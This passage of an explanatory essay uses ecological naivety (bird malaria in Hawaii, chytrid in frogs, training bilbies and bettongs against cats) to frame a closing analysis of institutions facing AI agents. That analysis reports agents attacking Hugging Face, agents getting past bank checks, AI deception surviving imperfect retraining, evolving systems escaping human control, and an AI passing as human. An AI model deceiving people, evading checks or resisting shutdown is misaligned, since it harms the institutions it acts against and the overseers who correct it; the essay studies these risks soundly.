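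A coalition called Birds, Not Mosquitoes began releases in 2023, with more than $49 million in federal money and $2.4 million from the state (Greenaway 2026, *In the War On Mosquitos, Bird Advocates Shift Their Game Plan*). Releases on Kauaʻi began in February 2025. That year, American Bird Conservancy announced the use of drones to reach remote forest on Maui (*Drones are Helping Prevent Bird Extinction in Hawai‘i*). The coalition had paused the technique in Hawaii by 1 December 2026 (The Wolbachia Project 2026, *Protecting Hawaiʻi's Native Birds Through Wolbachia*).

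It is still unclear whether the releases helped any birds. Malaria may not fall even if mosquito numbers do, so the National Fish and Wildlife Foundation's *Hawai‘i Conservation Program* (2026) is paying for blood tests on birds in the treated part of East Maui. The mosquitoes can fly several kilometres, so they can return to a small treated area from outside. Helicopters have also sprayed a bacterium that kills mosquito larvae over Kauaʻi's plateau. Hawaiʻi DLNR's *Mosquito control efforts in Alakaʻi Wilderness* (2025) describes a pilot of 270 acres and an expansion to about 1,000, but Mossman says that protecting the habitat would require treating thousands of acres.

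### A fungus that stops the heart

An even more widespread new disease affects amphibians. It is caused by the chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, which lives in the outer skin of frogs, toads and salamanders and spreads through water as swimming spores. Skin infections are seldom fatal in mammals, but they can kill amphibians, which use their skin to take in water and control the salts in their blood.

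Voyles, Young and colleagues (2009), in *Pathogenesis of Chytridiomycosis*, worked out how the infection kills green tree frogs. The skin of sick frogs moved less than half the normal amount of salts. Blood sodium fell by about 20% and potassium by about 50%, and the heart stopped. Sick frogs given salts by mouth lived about a day longer, which is good evidence that the salt loss kills them. Cane toad poison also stops the heart by upsetting the balance of sodium and potassium.

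The fungus probably came from East Asia. In *Recent Asian origin of chytrid fungi causing global amphibian declines*, O'Hanlon, Rieux and colleagues (2018) compared the genomes of more than 200 samples. Those from Korea were the most diverse, as expected near the source. The lineage that spread worldwide seems to have emerged in the early twentieth century, when the international trade in live amphibians was growing.

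If naivety explains the damage, Asian amphibians should cope with the fungus and others should not. Fu and Waldman (2019), in *Ancestral chytrid pathogen remains hypervirulent*, infected three Korean species and an Australian tree frog with a Korean strain and with the worldwide strain. The Korean animals quickly cleared both, while most of the Australian frogs died. The Korean strain made the Australian frogs ill even faster than the worldwide strain did, so a mild local strain does not explain why the Korean animals survived. They have a defence, which appears to be resistance. This is a cleaner test of naivety than most studies of predators or plants, although one Australian species cannot represent all unfamiliar hosts.

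### How many species has it harmed?

Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019), in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, attributed declines in at least 501 amphibian species, about 6.5% of those known, to the fungus. They presumed 90 of these extinct, and another 124 had declined by more than 90%. Declines were worst among large frogs with small ranges in wet parts of the Americas and Australia.

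Scheele's team had to reconstruct most of this count after the fact, because declines peaked in the 1980s and biologists did not identify the fungus until the late 1990s. For many species the team relied on expert judgement and on signs such as a sudden disappearance from intact forest. Lambert, Womack and colleagues (2020) replied in the same journal that the data and methods were "deficient", and that nobody yet knows which species the fungus has harmed, or how many. Scheele's team answered that its critics had considered too narrow a range of evidence.

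This argument resembles the one over Australia's mammals, and the same distinction helps. It is well established that the fungus can destroy whole communities of frogs. At El Copé in Panama, Lips, Brem and colleagues (2006) had tested frogs for years without finding it. It appeared in 2004, and within months frogs of many species were dying. The figure of 501 is less certain. It may include species that something else wiped out and omit others that vanished before anyone had described them.

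### Why some frogs are coming back

Scheele and colleagues found signs of recovery in only 12% of the declining species. These recoveries may have happened because the fungus became milder, since a pathogen that kills its host too quickly may have less time to spread. In *Shifts in disease dynamics in a tropical amphibian assemblage are not due to pathogen attenuation*, Voyles, Woodhams and colleagues (2018) tested this in Panama by comparing fungus collected during the outbreak with fungus collected about a decade later. The later samples were just as deadly. But the skin secretions of some frog species inhibited the fungus better than they had before the epidemic.

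The frogs may have evolved, but the survivors might also have acquired immunity or picked up helpful skin bacteria. A study in California gives more direct evidence on whether a better defence allows recovery. Knapp, Wilber and colleagues moved yellow-legged frogs from recovering populations to lakes where the species had died out (*Reintroduction of resistant frogs facilitates landscape-scale recovery*, 2024). Over 15 years, many of the new populations became established even though the fungus was still present.

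Some populations persist without any clear improvement in defence. In infected populations of Australia's alpine tree frog, nearly all adults die each year, but enough breed first to replace them. Scheele, Hunter and colleagues (2016) found in *High adult mortality in disease-challenged frog populations increases vulnerability to drought* that this leaves the species dangerously vulnerable to dry years, because one failed breeding season can wipe out almost a whole population.

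Warmth can also help frogs survive, since the fungus grows poorly above about 28°C. Waddle, Clulow and colleagues (2024), in *Hotspot shelters stimulate frog resistance to chytridiomycosis*, set up small greenhouses in outdoor enclosures and stacked bricks with holes inside them. Infected green and golden bell frogs chose to sit in the warm holes, and many cleared their infections. The team then exposed frogs to the fungus in cool conditions. About 86% of those that had already recovered with heat survived, compared with about 22% of those exposed for the first time.

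Warm bricks treat naivety only in individual frogs, much as eating a small toad teaches one goanna to avoid toads, so the next generation of tadpoles will need bricks too. The method suits frogs that like to bask, but it will be of little use to species that live in cold mountain streams, which are among the worst affected. The Hawaiian birds, by contrast, are safe only in the cold.

### Why becoming rare does not help

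When a disease has only one host species, the host's decline can end the outbreak before the species dies out. Suppose each sick frog in a pond of 1,000 infects four others, and contacts between frogs fall in proportion to their numbers. At 250 frogs, each sick frog infects only one other. Below that number the outbreak fades, usually leaving some frogs alive.

A common species that carries the fungus without falling ill can act as a reservoir host, infecting rarer species. If it gives each rare frog a 90% chance of infection every year, and infection kills 80% of the time, then 28% of the rare frogs survive each year, whether there are 1,000 of them or ten. Without breeding, 1,000 frogs would fall to 280 after one year, then to 78, 22 and six.

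Scheele, Hunter and colleagues (2017), in *Reservoir-host amplification of disease impact in an endangered amphibian*, found that northern corroboree frogs in south-eastern Australia had disappeared mainly from sites where the common eastern froglet was abundant. Corroboree frogs are very susceptible to the chytrid fungus, but laboratory results showed that the froglet can carry heavy infections for months without signs of disease. Of the froglets sampled in the field, 79% had the fungus. The survey cannot exclude some other difference between the sites, but the laboratory results make the froglet a likely cause of the disappearances. Its role resembles that of the skinks on Guam, which fed the snakes that ate the last birds, except that no predator has to find the corroboree frog.

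In Hawaii, two native birds, the malaria-tolerant ʻamakihi and the still-common ʻapapane, may be more dangerous to an ʻiʻiwi than any introduced bird. Native birds carry more malaria parasites in their blood than introduced birds do, and those that survive usually stay infected for life. Introduced birds may also spread the disease, since most live with it unharmed, and *Mitigating Future Avian Malaria Threats to Hawaiian Forest Birds from Climate Change* includes the Japanese white-eye in its model as a possible reservoir. Conservationists have considered moving tolerant ʻamakihi into new forests, which could save the ʻamakihi there but put other birds at greater risk.

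Reservoirs also make it hard to return captive animals to the wild. An ʻakikiki bred behind mosquito netting is as naive to the parasite as its grandparents were, and the parasite will still be in the forest when the bird is released, however long its species has been gone.

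## Can naive animals be taught to recognise predators before release?

Animals returned to the wild are often naive to predators as well as diseases. Only 123 of 380 attempts to move animals to new sites in Australia between 1880 and 2009 succeeded, according to a count cited in *Reversing the effects of evolutionary prey naiveté through controlled predator exposure* (Ross, Letnic and colleagues, 2019). Introduced predators contributed to 80% of the failures among mammals.

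Captive-bred animals are individually naive, and also evolutionarily naive if the local predators are introduced. Wild animals from a fenced reserve or a predator-free island are in much the same position, and their inherited defences may have weakened, as they did in the quolls on Astell Island.

Released animals also die for reasons other than naivety. They do not know where to find food or shelter, and *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté* adds that captive-bred animals often wander long distances and behave abnormally. *The fitness consequences of wildlife conservation translocations* (Gross, Wilson and Wolak, 2023) pooled 171 studies that compared released animals with wild residents of the same species. The released animals did worse, with an odds ratio of 0.36. For survival, this means that if half the residents survive a given period, about 26% of the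 released animals do. Wild animals moved from elsewhere did about as badly as captive-bred ones, so being moved seems to be dangerous in itself, and training animals to recognise predators can remove only part of that danger.

### Pairing a predator with a fright

In the classical training method, trainers expose an animal to a predator's call, its scent or a model of it while something unpleasant happens. They may fire elastic bands or a water pistol at the animal, stage an attack with a stuffed predator on wheels, or play the alarm call of the animal's own species. The animal should then react to the predator's cue alone. The damselfish experiments on the Great Barrier Reef used the same principle.

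An animal that reacts differently to a predator after training may not have learned to recognise it. It may have become nervous of everything, so researchers also need to test its reaction to a harmless animal. Handling may have made it warier, so they need a comparison group that is handled and shown the predator but not frightened. They also need to repeat the test weeks later, because animals may forget, as most of the quolls in Indigo's taste-aversion trials did.

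Even an animal that passes all these tests may not live longer after release, and most training programmes never checked. An exception was a programme for the greater bilby, a burrowing marsupial about the size of a rabbit. *Prey Naivety*, from Arid Recovery, a fenced reserve in the South Australian desert, describes how researchers there frightened wild bilbies with a fake cat and real cat scent. When they later put cat scent on the bilbies' burrows, trained bilbies moved to new burrows, while untrained ones tended to return. The researchers then released both groups where feral cats lived. Only one trained and one untrained bilby died in six months, too few deaths to show whether training had helped.

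Training with live animals has produced better results. Ross and colleagues describe a project in Saudi Arabia that trained captive-bred houbara bustards, large ground-living birds, before release. Some birds met a live, muzzled fox and others met a model fox, both accompanied by houbara alarm calls. Only the birds that met the live fox survived better. In the United States, young prairie dogs trained with an experienced adult survived better than those trained without one, and about as well as wild-raised young.

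Neither result shows that training works against an introduced predator. According to *Harnessing natural selection*, every study up to 2015 that found better survival in trained captive-bred animals involved native predators. Reviving a defence that an animal's ancestors had is probably easier than building a new one.

Gross and colleagues also looked at preparation before release, which they call enrichment. In the few studies that compared prepared and unprepared animals with wild residents, the odds ratio for survival was 0.75 for prepared animals and 0.06 for unprepared ones. If half the residents survive, that means about 43% of prepared animals and 6% of unprepared ones do. But the 95% interval for prepared animals runs from 1% to 90% survival, and the wider set of studies shows signs of publication bias. Enrichment also includes natural enclosures, extra food after release and shorter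 captivity, so the result is only weak evidence about predator training in particular.

### Living with a few cats

In 2015 *Harnessing natural selection* proposed using real predators to train prey. Managers would put a few sterilised, radio-collared cats into a large fenced area with plenty of threatened prey, and keep neighbouring areas free of cats as insurance. Some prey would die, but others would learn by escaping an attack or watching one. Survivors with useful inherited traits would tend to pass them on to their young. Managers would not have to guess which traits mattered, because predation would select for them. They would set a maximum acceptable decline in prey beforehand, and remove the cats if losses reached it.

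In a trial at Arid Recovery, researchers moved 352 burrowing bettongs in late 2014 to a paddock of 26 square kilometres that contained one feral cat, and added five neutered cats in mid-2015. The bettongs came from island populations that had lived almost without mammalian predators for about 7,000 years. *Predator exposure improves anti-predator responses in a threatened mammal* (West, Letnic and colleagues, 2017) compared 23 radio-collared bettongs from this group with ten moved to a paddock without cats.

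Six months after the move, the two groups did not differ in flight initiation distance. By 12 months, the distance had increased by about 18 metres more in the cat paddock than in the other, and the gap was the same at 18 months. Most of the cats arrived after about six months, so this timing fits an effect of the cats. The bettongs in the cat paddock also approached food trays more slowly, though they did not look up more while eating. West and colleagues had measured the same individuals before the move, so the bettongs probably learned to flee earlier. But only seven remained in each group at the last flight test, and they were fleeing from a person with a light rather than from a cat.

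The bettongs' bodies seemed to change as well. In *Designer prey*, Moseby, Letnic and colleagues (2018) found that after 18 to 22 months, males in the cat paddock had hind feet averaging 105.1 mm, compared with 103.3 mm in the population they came from. Longer feet might help a bettong escape. But foot length at release did not predict which animals survived, as it should have if cats had been killing the males with shorter feet. Moseby and colleagues point out that many of the 234 bettongs they assumed dead may have been alive and avoiding their traps, which would hide such a link. The population had also grown from 352 to 514, so the cats were probably not killing enough bettongs to cause strong selection.

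*Addressing prey naivety in native mammals by accelerating selection for antipredator traits* followed the bettongs for five years. Those living with cats had longer flight distances, larger hind feet and larger heads than the comparison population. The differences in flight distance and foot length kept growing, which makes them less likely to be chance differences between two samples. But there was only one paddock with cats, so food or crowding could also have affected the animals' growth.

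Researchers added more cats after October 2016, and these began to breed. Arid Recovery estimated the bettong population at 858 by April 2017, but heavy predation later caused it to crash. The bettongs' wariness and longer feet were not enough to protect them from a larger number of cats.

### Did experience keep the animals alive?

Ross and colleagues used bilbies for the first experimental test of whether living with cats improves survival after release. They took some bilbies from a paddock where they had lived with cats for two years and others from a paddock without cats. They first watched 36 of them in a small pen. During the first five minutes after leaving an artificial burrow, the bilbies that had lived with cats moved less and spent more time under cover. The difference was gone after ten minutes, perhaps because no threat had appeared.

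The researchers then put radio transmitters on 21 bilbies from each paddock and released them into a third paddock, which held ten cats, according to Arid Recovery. In the first week, about nine of the unexposed bilbies (43%) died, compared with about three of the exposed ones (14%). By day 40, 71% of the unexposed bilbies whose fate was known had died, compared with 33% of the exposed ones. These later figures overstate the death rate in both groups because they leave out bilbies that lost their transmitters while still alive. All the carcasses the researchers tested carried cat DNA.

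The difference in survival is large, but it depends on few animals and could just about be due to chance (p = 0.042). Each group came from a single paddock, and the paddock with cats also had rabbits. The trial also cannot separate learning from selection, since the cats may have killed the most naive bilbies before the release. That distinction hardly matters to a manager choosing which animals to release next week. It matters more for the animals' descendants, which will inherit an evolved defence but may have to acquire a learned one for themselves.

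A later release of burrowing bettongs was less encouraging. Researchers moved both bettongs that had lived with cats for at least three years and unexposed bettongs to a new site with a moderate number of cats. Previous exposure did not explain which animals survived. In a second release, when there were fewer cats, bettongs with larger hind feet lived longer. Exposure might therefore help indirectly if it produces animals with larger feet, but this is much weaker evidence than a direct difference in survival would be.

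### Do lessons about one predator carry over?

An accident at Arid Recovery showed that experience with cats may give bettongs little protection against foxes. In 2008, 66 bettongs were moved into the paddock later used for the cat experiment, where feral cats were already living. They survived there for three years. A single fox got in during the summer of 2011–12, and by March 2013 no bettongs were left. Their experience with cats did not prevent the loss, though it may have delayed it; nobody compared them with bettongs that had never met a cat.

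Scent tests at the reserve suggest that some learning transfers to unfamiliar predators. Bettongs that had lived with cats were slow to approach the scent of both cats and Tasmanian devils, although they had never met devils, while bettongs without experience of cats reacted to neither scent.

If lessons about one predator carried over reliably to others, managers could train prey with a native predator, which would be worth restoring anyway. Stepkovitch, Van der Weyde and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Reintroducing native predators improves antipredator responses in naïve prey*, after conservationists had returned western quolls (also called chuditch) to parts of Arid Recovery. They compared bettongs living with quolls to bettongs behind a quoll-proof electric fence.

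Bettongs that lived with quolls spent less time eating with their heads down. Males also fled sooner from people, but the researchers tested only three males from the quoll area and four from the other, and females showed no difference. The quoll-exposed bettongs were also warier of food trays scented with quoll, cat or rabbit body odour. Rabbits are harmless to bettongs, so the bettongs were probably reacting to an unfamiliar smell. Stuffed quolls and cats made no clear difference. Tests with droppings gave a slight hint that quoll-exposed bettongs recognised cats, but bettongs without experience of quolls tended to react to cat droppings too.

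The team also tested spinifex hopping mice, small desert rodents. Mice that lived with quolls became warier near a stuffed quoll, and mice that lived with cats outside the reserve became warier near a stuffed cat. Neither group reacted this way to the other predator. Mice that lived with neither predator were, if anything, less wary of the stuffed animals than of a bucket.

General wariness may still be useful, as it was for the young parrotfish that did not recognise lionfish. Stepkovitch and colleagues suggest that bettongs might not need to tell cats from quolls either, but they did not measure survival. There is reason for doubt, because foxes destroyed the earlier bettongs even though those animals had lived with a predator more fox-like than a quoll.

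### How dangerous should the lesson be?

Animals can learn from a predator only if most of them survive meeting it. Cats are better for this than foxes, because even a few foxes can kill far more than they eat and quickly reduce a population. West and colleagues mention that many western quolls escaped attacks by cats at an earlier release, often with horrific injuries. Escaping a cat is closer to what the animal will face in the wild than being squirted with a water pistol. A resident cat also exposes prey to its tracks, scent and sounds for months, so they can learn which signs go together without people having to choose the signs.

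The number of predators at the release site matters just as much. Suppose a naive bettong has a 50% chance of surviving each meeting with a cat, an experienced one has a 75% chance, and nothing else kills them. Suppose also that the population holds steady if 60% of adults survive each year. With one meeting a year, the naive population shrinks and the experienced one grows. With eight, only 0.4% of the naive animals and 10% of the experienced ones survive the year, so both populations collapse. If most bettongs never meet a cat, both populations are safe. Training therefore determines whether a population persists only when meetings with cats are neither very rare nor very frequent, and managers will usually have to keep controlling predators after a release.

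This may help explain why experience seemed to help the bilbies but not the bettongs. The bilbies' release paddock held ten cats in 37 square kilometres, or about 0.27 per square kilometre, which is within the range the exposed bilbies had already lived with. The two species differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. *Harnessing natural selection* recommends adding predators gradually, up to the density found outside the fence, and checking at each stage whether the prey can cope.

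### Is it right to let cats kill threatened animals?

In deliberate exposure, conservationists arrange for some members of a threatened species to die, often painfully, and use the cats as tools. *Harnessing natural selection* argues that naive animals already die in ordinary releases, often without establishing a population, and that people would otherwise have killed the cats. It also argues that the benefit of a recovered population would outweigh the suffering of the animals that die in training. Killing off the least wary animals may reduce genetic diversity, but a larger wild population could eventually restore some of it.

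That reply depends on how strong the evidence is that exposure saves lives later. The bilby results allow a rough calculation. Among bilbies with known fates, 29% of the unexposed and 67% of the exposed survived for 40 days. If 100 naive bilbies were released immediately, 29 would be alive after 40 days. Training them first would save more only if at least 44 of the 100 survived the training. Births in the paddock would strengthen the case for training, while deaths after day 40 could change the result either way. Ross and colleagues do not know how many bilbies the cats killed during the two years of exposure, but camera records suggest that the population grew.

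The evidence is weaker for bettongs, because exposed animals have not clearly survived better after release. Some species are too small, too rare or too long isolated from predators to risk exposing at all. Ross and colleagues suggest exposing only part of a population and then returning the survivors to the rest, so that their behaviour or genes can spread while most animals stay behind the fence.

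## Why might human institutions be naive toward AI agents, and why might they not?

Ecologists developed the idea of naivety for animals and plants, but banks, courts and security teams may be in a similar position toward AI agents. These are AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps and use software tools with little supervision. The argument for institutional naivety has three premises:

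1. Institutions built their defences against human adversaries and ordinary software.
2. AI agents differ from both. They work faster than people, their operators can copy them, and each attempt at a task costs little.
3. A defence that relies on an adversary being slow, unique or expensive may therefore fail against an agent.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but the second needs qualifying. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, a newsletter essay prompted by OpenAI's agents attacking the AI company Hugging Face, points out that somebody has to pay for the computing power a capable model uses, which limits how many copies can run.

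The third premise is the weakest, because some old defences work whoever the adversary is. A rule that two employees must approve any large payment can stop an AI agent as well as a human thief. The law also has long experience of people who act on behalf of others, so AI agents fit what ecologists would call a familiar archetype. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds agency law useful for identifying the problems AI agents cause, such as divided loyalty and knowing more than the person they serve. But he doubts that the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

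### Comparisons with living things

The main biological comparison comes from *Evolvable AI*, which the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published in PNAS in April 2026. They warn in the abstract that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose which systems get copied, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which systems spread in open environments and human control erodes. In ecosystem scenarios, they expect cheating, parasitism and deception to evolve, as these behaviors have in very simple digital systems.

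This argument does not depend on intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. According to the release, any imperfect control on copying will also favour whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry therefore want people to keep complete, centralised control over AI "reproduction".

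Imperfect controls can quickly lose their effect. Suppose 1% of the agents attacking a bank have a trick that gets past its checks, and the checks stop 90% of the rest. If operators copy whichever agents succeed, the share with the trick rises to about 9% after one round and 50% after two. The agents don't need to reproduce by themselves for this to happen, because a fraudster who reuses whatever worked has the same effect.

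TechRadar's headline, *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, attributes the comparison to experts, but the phrase "invasive species" appears in neither the abstract nor the release. Hyperdimensional does liken self-sustaining agents to a new species entering an ecosystem. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) compares agents to bacteria because agents could pass on strategies through text or code, much as bacteria can pass resistance genes to unrelated bacteria. But bacteria cannot plan, so the paper also compares agents to insurgents hiding in a larger population. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses models from ecology to derive indicators of danger.

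In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species" and compare it instead to electricity and the internet. Their objection weakens the biological comparison more than the claim that institutions could be naive, because Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn about what AI could evolve into, whereas an institution could be naive toward agents already on sale.

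### Three ways an institution could fail

Peter Banks and Chris Dickman devised the three levels of naivety to describe prey, so the levels can help classify institutional failures but cannot predict them.

At level 1, the institution mistakes an agent for a person or routine software. Hyperdimensional predicts that some agents will support themselves by doing jobs on platforms such as Upwork. A platform that mistakes an agent for a human freelancer may check its ratings and pay it on time without asking who, if anyone, controls it.

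The detection rule for prey shows how this can happen even when agents leave clues. Suppose a bank believes that one login in 10,000 comes from a thief's agent, and that letting one in costs 100 times as much as blocking an honest customer. It should then block a login only if the evidence is about 100 times more likely to come from such an agent than from a customer. If thieves' agents increase to one login in 100, the threshold should fall to about 1. If the signals are as clear as those in the earlier prey example, a bank that keeps its old threshold misses about 90% of these agents. A bank that lowers it misses about 16%, but also blocks 16% of honest customers. Banks therefore need better signals as well as an up-to-date estimate of how common these agents are. Hyperdimensional proposes giving every agent a permanent identifier, tied to a responsible person where there is one, but says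 such a system is a long way off.

A bank also has to know whom an agent is working for. A fox is always a danger to a bettong, but an agent logging in to a bank may be paying a customer's gas bill. If the bank blocks every agent, it treats harmless ones as threats, as prey do when they flee from ecotourists.

At level 2, the institution recognises the agent but uses a tool that doesn't work on it. When an online marketplace bans a dishonest human seller, the seller loses a reputation that took time to build. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points out that such sanctions are weaker against AI agents because operators can copy or replace them, or run them under changing identities. Courts can threaten the person behind the agent, but according to *How to Count AIs* (2026), that person may be dead, unable to pay, hard to find or outside the court's jurisdiction.

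The proposed remedies differ over whom to deter. Törnberg would hold identifiable people or organisations responsible, using records of what each agent did and which model it ran on. *How to Count AIs* argues that the law must also be able to identify agents with stable goals, hold them accountable and give them incentives of their own. Törnberg's approach is the safer starting point, because courts already know how to punish people and companies, but it offers little help when nobody can find the operator. Penalising the agent would help in that case only if it responds to penalties, whereas cutting off its passwords and computing power doesn't require it to respond. Törnberg warns that agents may respond to incentives in unfamiliar ways.

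At level 3, the response is right but too slow or too weak. Suppose a scientific journal can obtain 200 reviews a month, two for each of 100 manuscripts. If agents help raise submissions to 1,000, the journal needs 2,000 reviews. Careful review is still the right way to catch bad papers, but most papers will not get it. Törnberg suggests requiring operators to supply adequate reviews before they can submit, though he expects some to write superficial reviews or collude. Reviews by agents also add less than the same number of independent reviews, because agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes.

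A sound response can also fail because it comes too late. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when interactions between trading algorithms contributed to a 15-minute fall in the US stock market that cost about $1 trillion. Those algorithms were much simpler than today's agents, but a regulator who needed half an hour to confirm the problem and call the exchanges would have been too late. Automatic limits can act in time if someone sets them beforehand.

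### Can institutions learn before the first attack?

The best reason to doubt that the ecological pattern will repeat with AI agents is that people have more ways to learn about a threat than animals do. A bettong usually has to meet a cat, or watch another bettong meet one, before it can learn about cats. Institutions can read about an attack on somebody else, and developers can test an agent before releasing it.

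In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose checking whether an agent can start new copies of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist, how they change, what selects among the variants, and which outside systems the agent can reach. They would make release depend on explicit limits, such as a ban on acquiring cloud computing without human approval, and on tests of whether the agent accepts being shut down.

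But tests can miss rare failures. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that testers will increasingly have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour. If an agent fails dangerously once in 10,000 tasks, 1,000 tests have about a 90% chance of finding nothing, but the agent would fail about 100 times in a million tasks in use. Testing agents separately can also miss what they do together. SIPRI found no framework that required or enabled AI companies to test how their agents interact. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, use a population model to argue that even if a small group fails to spread, a larger one may still be unsafe.

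### Does it matter that people breed the agents?

The philosopher Maarten Boudry answered the PNAS paper in the same journal in July 2026 with a letter called "Domesticated, not feral". He gives the full argument in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, where he says that companies, regulators and customers all favour obedient and helpful AI, so the docile systems get copied. Even the most experimental self-improving agents that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe compete on coding tests that people chose.

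Müller and his co-authors reply that animal breeders selected traits such as fur colour and milk yield, which don't affect how easily people can control the animal, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which does. Boudry answers that chess programs became far better than any human without becoming harder to control. This shows that skill alone need not produce a desire to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, so the example is weak evidence about an agent that can run code and spend money.

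Boudry also argues that developers select against deception by retraining models that behave deceptively. But this works only against the deception that developers detect. If some goes unnoticed, retraining could favour the versions that hide it best, which is the danger of imperfect control that the PNAS paper describes. Boudry doubts that current models deceive in the biological sense at all. He says they produce deceptive text in situations where a human character would, because developers train them on human writing.

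However, domestication mainly protects the owner. Dogs are thoroughly domesticated, yet some kill bandicoots. Similarly, an agent can obey a fraudster perfectly while getting past a bank's checks. Boudry accepts that bad actors may breed AI for attack, but attributes the harm to their intentions rather than to blind evolution. That distinction gives a court someone to punish, but the bank has to stop the agent in either case.

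The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Simon Friederich had already conceded that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He expects any that do escape to cause an arms race rather than a catastrophe, because defenders have kept up with computer viruses for decades. Computer viruses are a fair precedent, since institutions learned to defend against them. His other reason, that predators rarely kill off all their prey, is less reassuring when prey meet a predator for the first time, as the loss of Guam's forest birds shows.

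They also disagree about how cautious to be. Müller and colleagues want to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that excessive caution also kills people, and gives the example of countries that suspended a COVID vaccine over blood clots when COVID itself caused far more. The detection rule has to account for both the harm of missing a predator, which corresponds to Müller and colleagues' concern, and the harm of fleeing needlessly, which corresponds to Boudry's.

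### Which side learns faster?

AI agents may also misread human institutions. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* (2026) reports, based on a podcast's summary, that an investigation into the Hugging Face attack found the agents had failed to consider how humans would react. This evidence is second-hand and comes from one incident, but the agents' failure resembles the novelty disadvantage of an introduced crab that cannot defend itself against local predators.

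The disadvantage may be smaller for agents than for crabs, because agents learn from human writing that includes laws, court judgments and accounts of past frauds. An agent can know a good deal about banks before any bank has dealt with it. Some introduced predators have the same novelty advantage. But much of what protects a bank, such as its current fraud rules and the habits of experienced staff, is not in the written record.

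Institutions also have to keep learning, because each new model may make old lessons less useful. Crawley and Tanaka say that developers would need to re-estimate safe population sizes for every model generation. Rana and Singh point to agents that can revise their own prompts and memory while running, so an agent may no longer match the version that passed its tests. Institutions are also bringing AI into their own systems, and Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that its adoption in US critical infrastructure is moving faster than the ability to guard against the risks.

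Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. Slow adoption gives institutions time, but it also slows their defences, and a criminal can use an agent against a bank before the bank has reorganised. Kapoor and colleagues regard institutions as an important source of stability but think they need serious reform. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central.

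Resilience resembles a host's tolerance of disease, because it limits the harm from an attack that succeeds. It is especially useful against level 1 naivety, since a hospital that can restore its records from an offline backup is protected even if it never recognised the intruder. Resilience can also share tolerance's drawback, because a bank that simply absorbs its losses leaves the agent free to attack the next bank.

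### What observations would favour each side?

Total losses don't show whether institutions are naive toward agents. Suppose people attempt 1,000 frauds against a bank and 50 succeed, while agents attempt 100,000 and 5,000 succeed. The agents do far more damage, but the bank stops 95% of the attempts by each group, so it is no more naive toward agents than toward people. As with Guam's snakes, the damage is largely due to their numbers.

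A better test would send human testers and agents against the same institution, with the same access and goal, without warning its staff. Researchers would record how often staff noticed each type of intruder, how they responded and whether the response worked. A higher success rate per attempt for agents would support the naivety argument, while similar rates would support the sceptics. If agents did better, repeating the test with them slowed to human speed would help to show why. If the gap disappeared, the problem would be speed (level 3). If it remained, staff would probably be failing to recognise the agents or responding in the wrong way.

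Whether institutions can learn to stop AI agents needs a separate test. If institutions that have only read about an attack stop the next one as reliably as those that suffered it, and still do so after a new model comes out, they have an advantage that bettongs lack. If losses return with each new model, their experience is more like that of the Arid Recovery bettongs that knew cats but not foxes. A low number of reported incidents would not support either view, because an institution that never recognises agents would have no incidents to report.

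The dispute about evolution depends on different evidence. If the process were truly Darwinian, Boudry would expect deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass the trait on. Rana and Singh want developers to keep records of each agent's ancestry, including its prompts, memories and tools. Those records could show whether this is happening and whether people are still choosing which agents get copied.

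## How have institutions fared against AI agents so far?

The evidence consists of a few controlled tests, one unauthorised experiment and the incidents that companies have disclosed. None of it compares agents with human intruders under the same conditions, so telling naivety from other causes of failure takes care. An institution is naive if it fails because it lacks experience with agents. It is negligent if it had the knowledge or tools to cope but did not use them. If a competent human could have got in just as easily, its defences were weak.

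### Can people tell an AI from a person?

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 284 students and online workers. Each interrogator messaged a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to act like an introverted young person who used slang, and 36% of the time without that persona. They picked ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, 23% of the time.

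Interrogators who were guessing would have picked the model as the human about half the time. They picked it 73% of the time, so they must have noticed some difference between the model and the human and misread it. The reason they gave most often was the witness's style, such as a typo or a casual tone. Those were probably good signs of a human when chatbots wrote stiffly, so this looks like level 1 naivety caused by outdated cues.

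People who used chatbots often or knew more about them were not consistently better at spotting one. The interrogators' questions mattered more. Most made small talk, but interrogators were most accurate when they said something strange to see how the witness would react or tried a known trick for derailing chatbots.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's original instructions more closely in *A Rigorous Turing Test* and found almost the opposite, with only one participant mistaking the model for a human. But they tested GPT-4, an older model. Recognition seems to depend heavily on the model, its instructions and the rules of the test.

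Participants in both studies knew that one of the two was a machine, whereas a bank clerk has little reason to suspect a machine and, under the detection rule, will need much stronger evidence. However, a clerk can ask for proof of identity.

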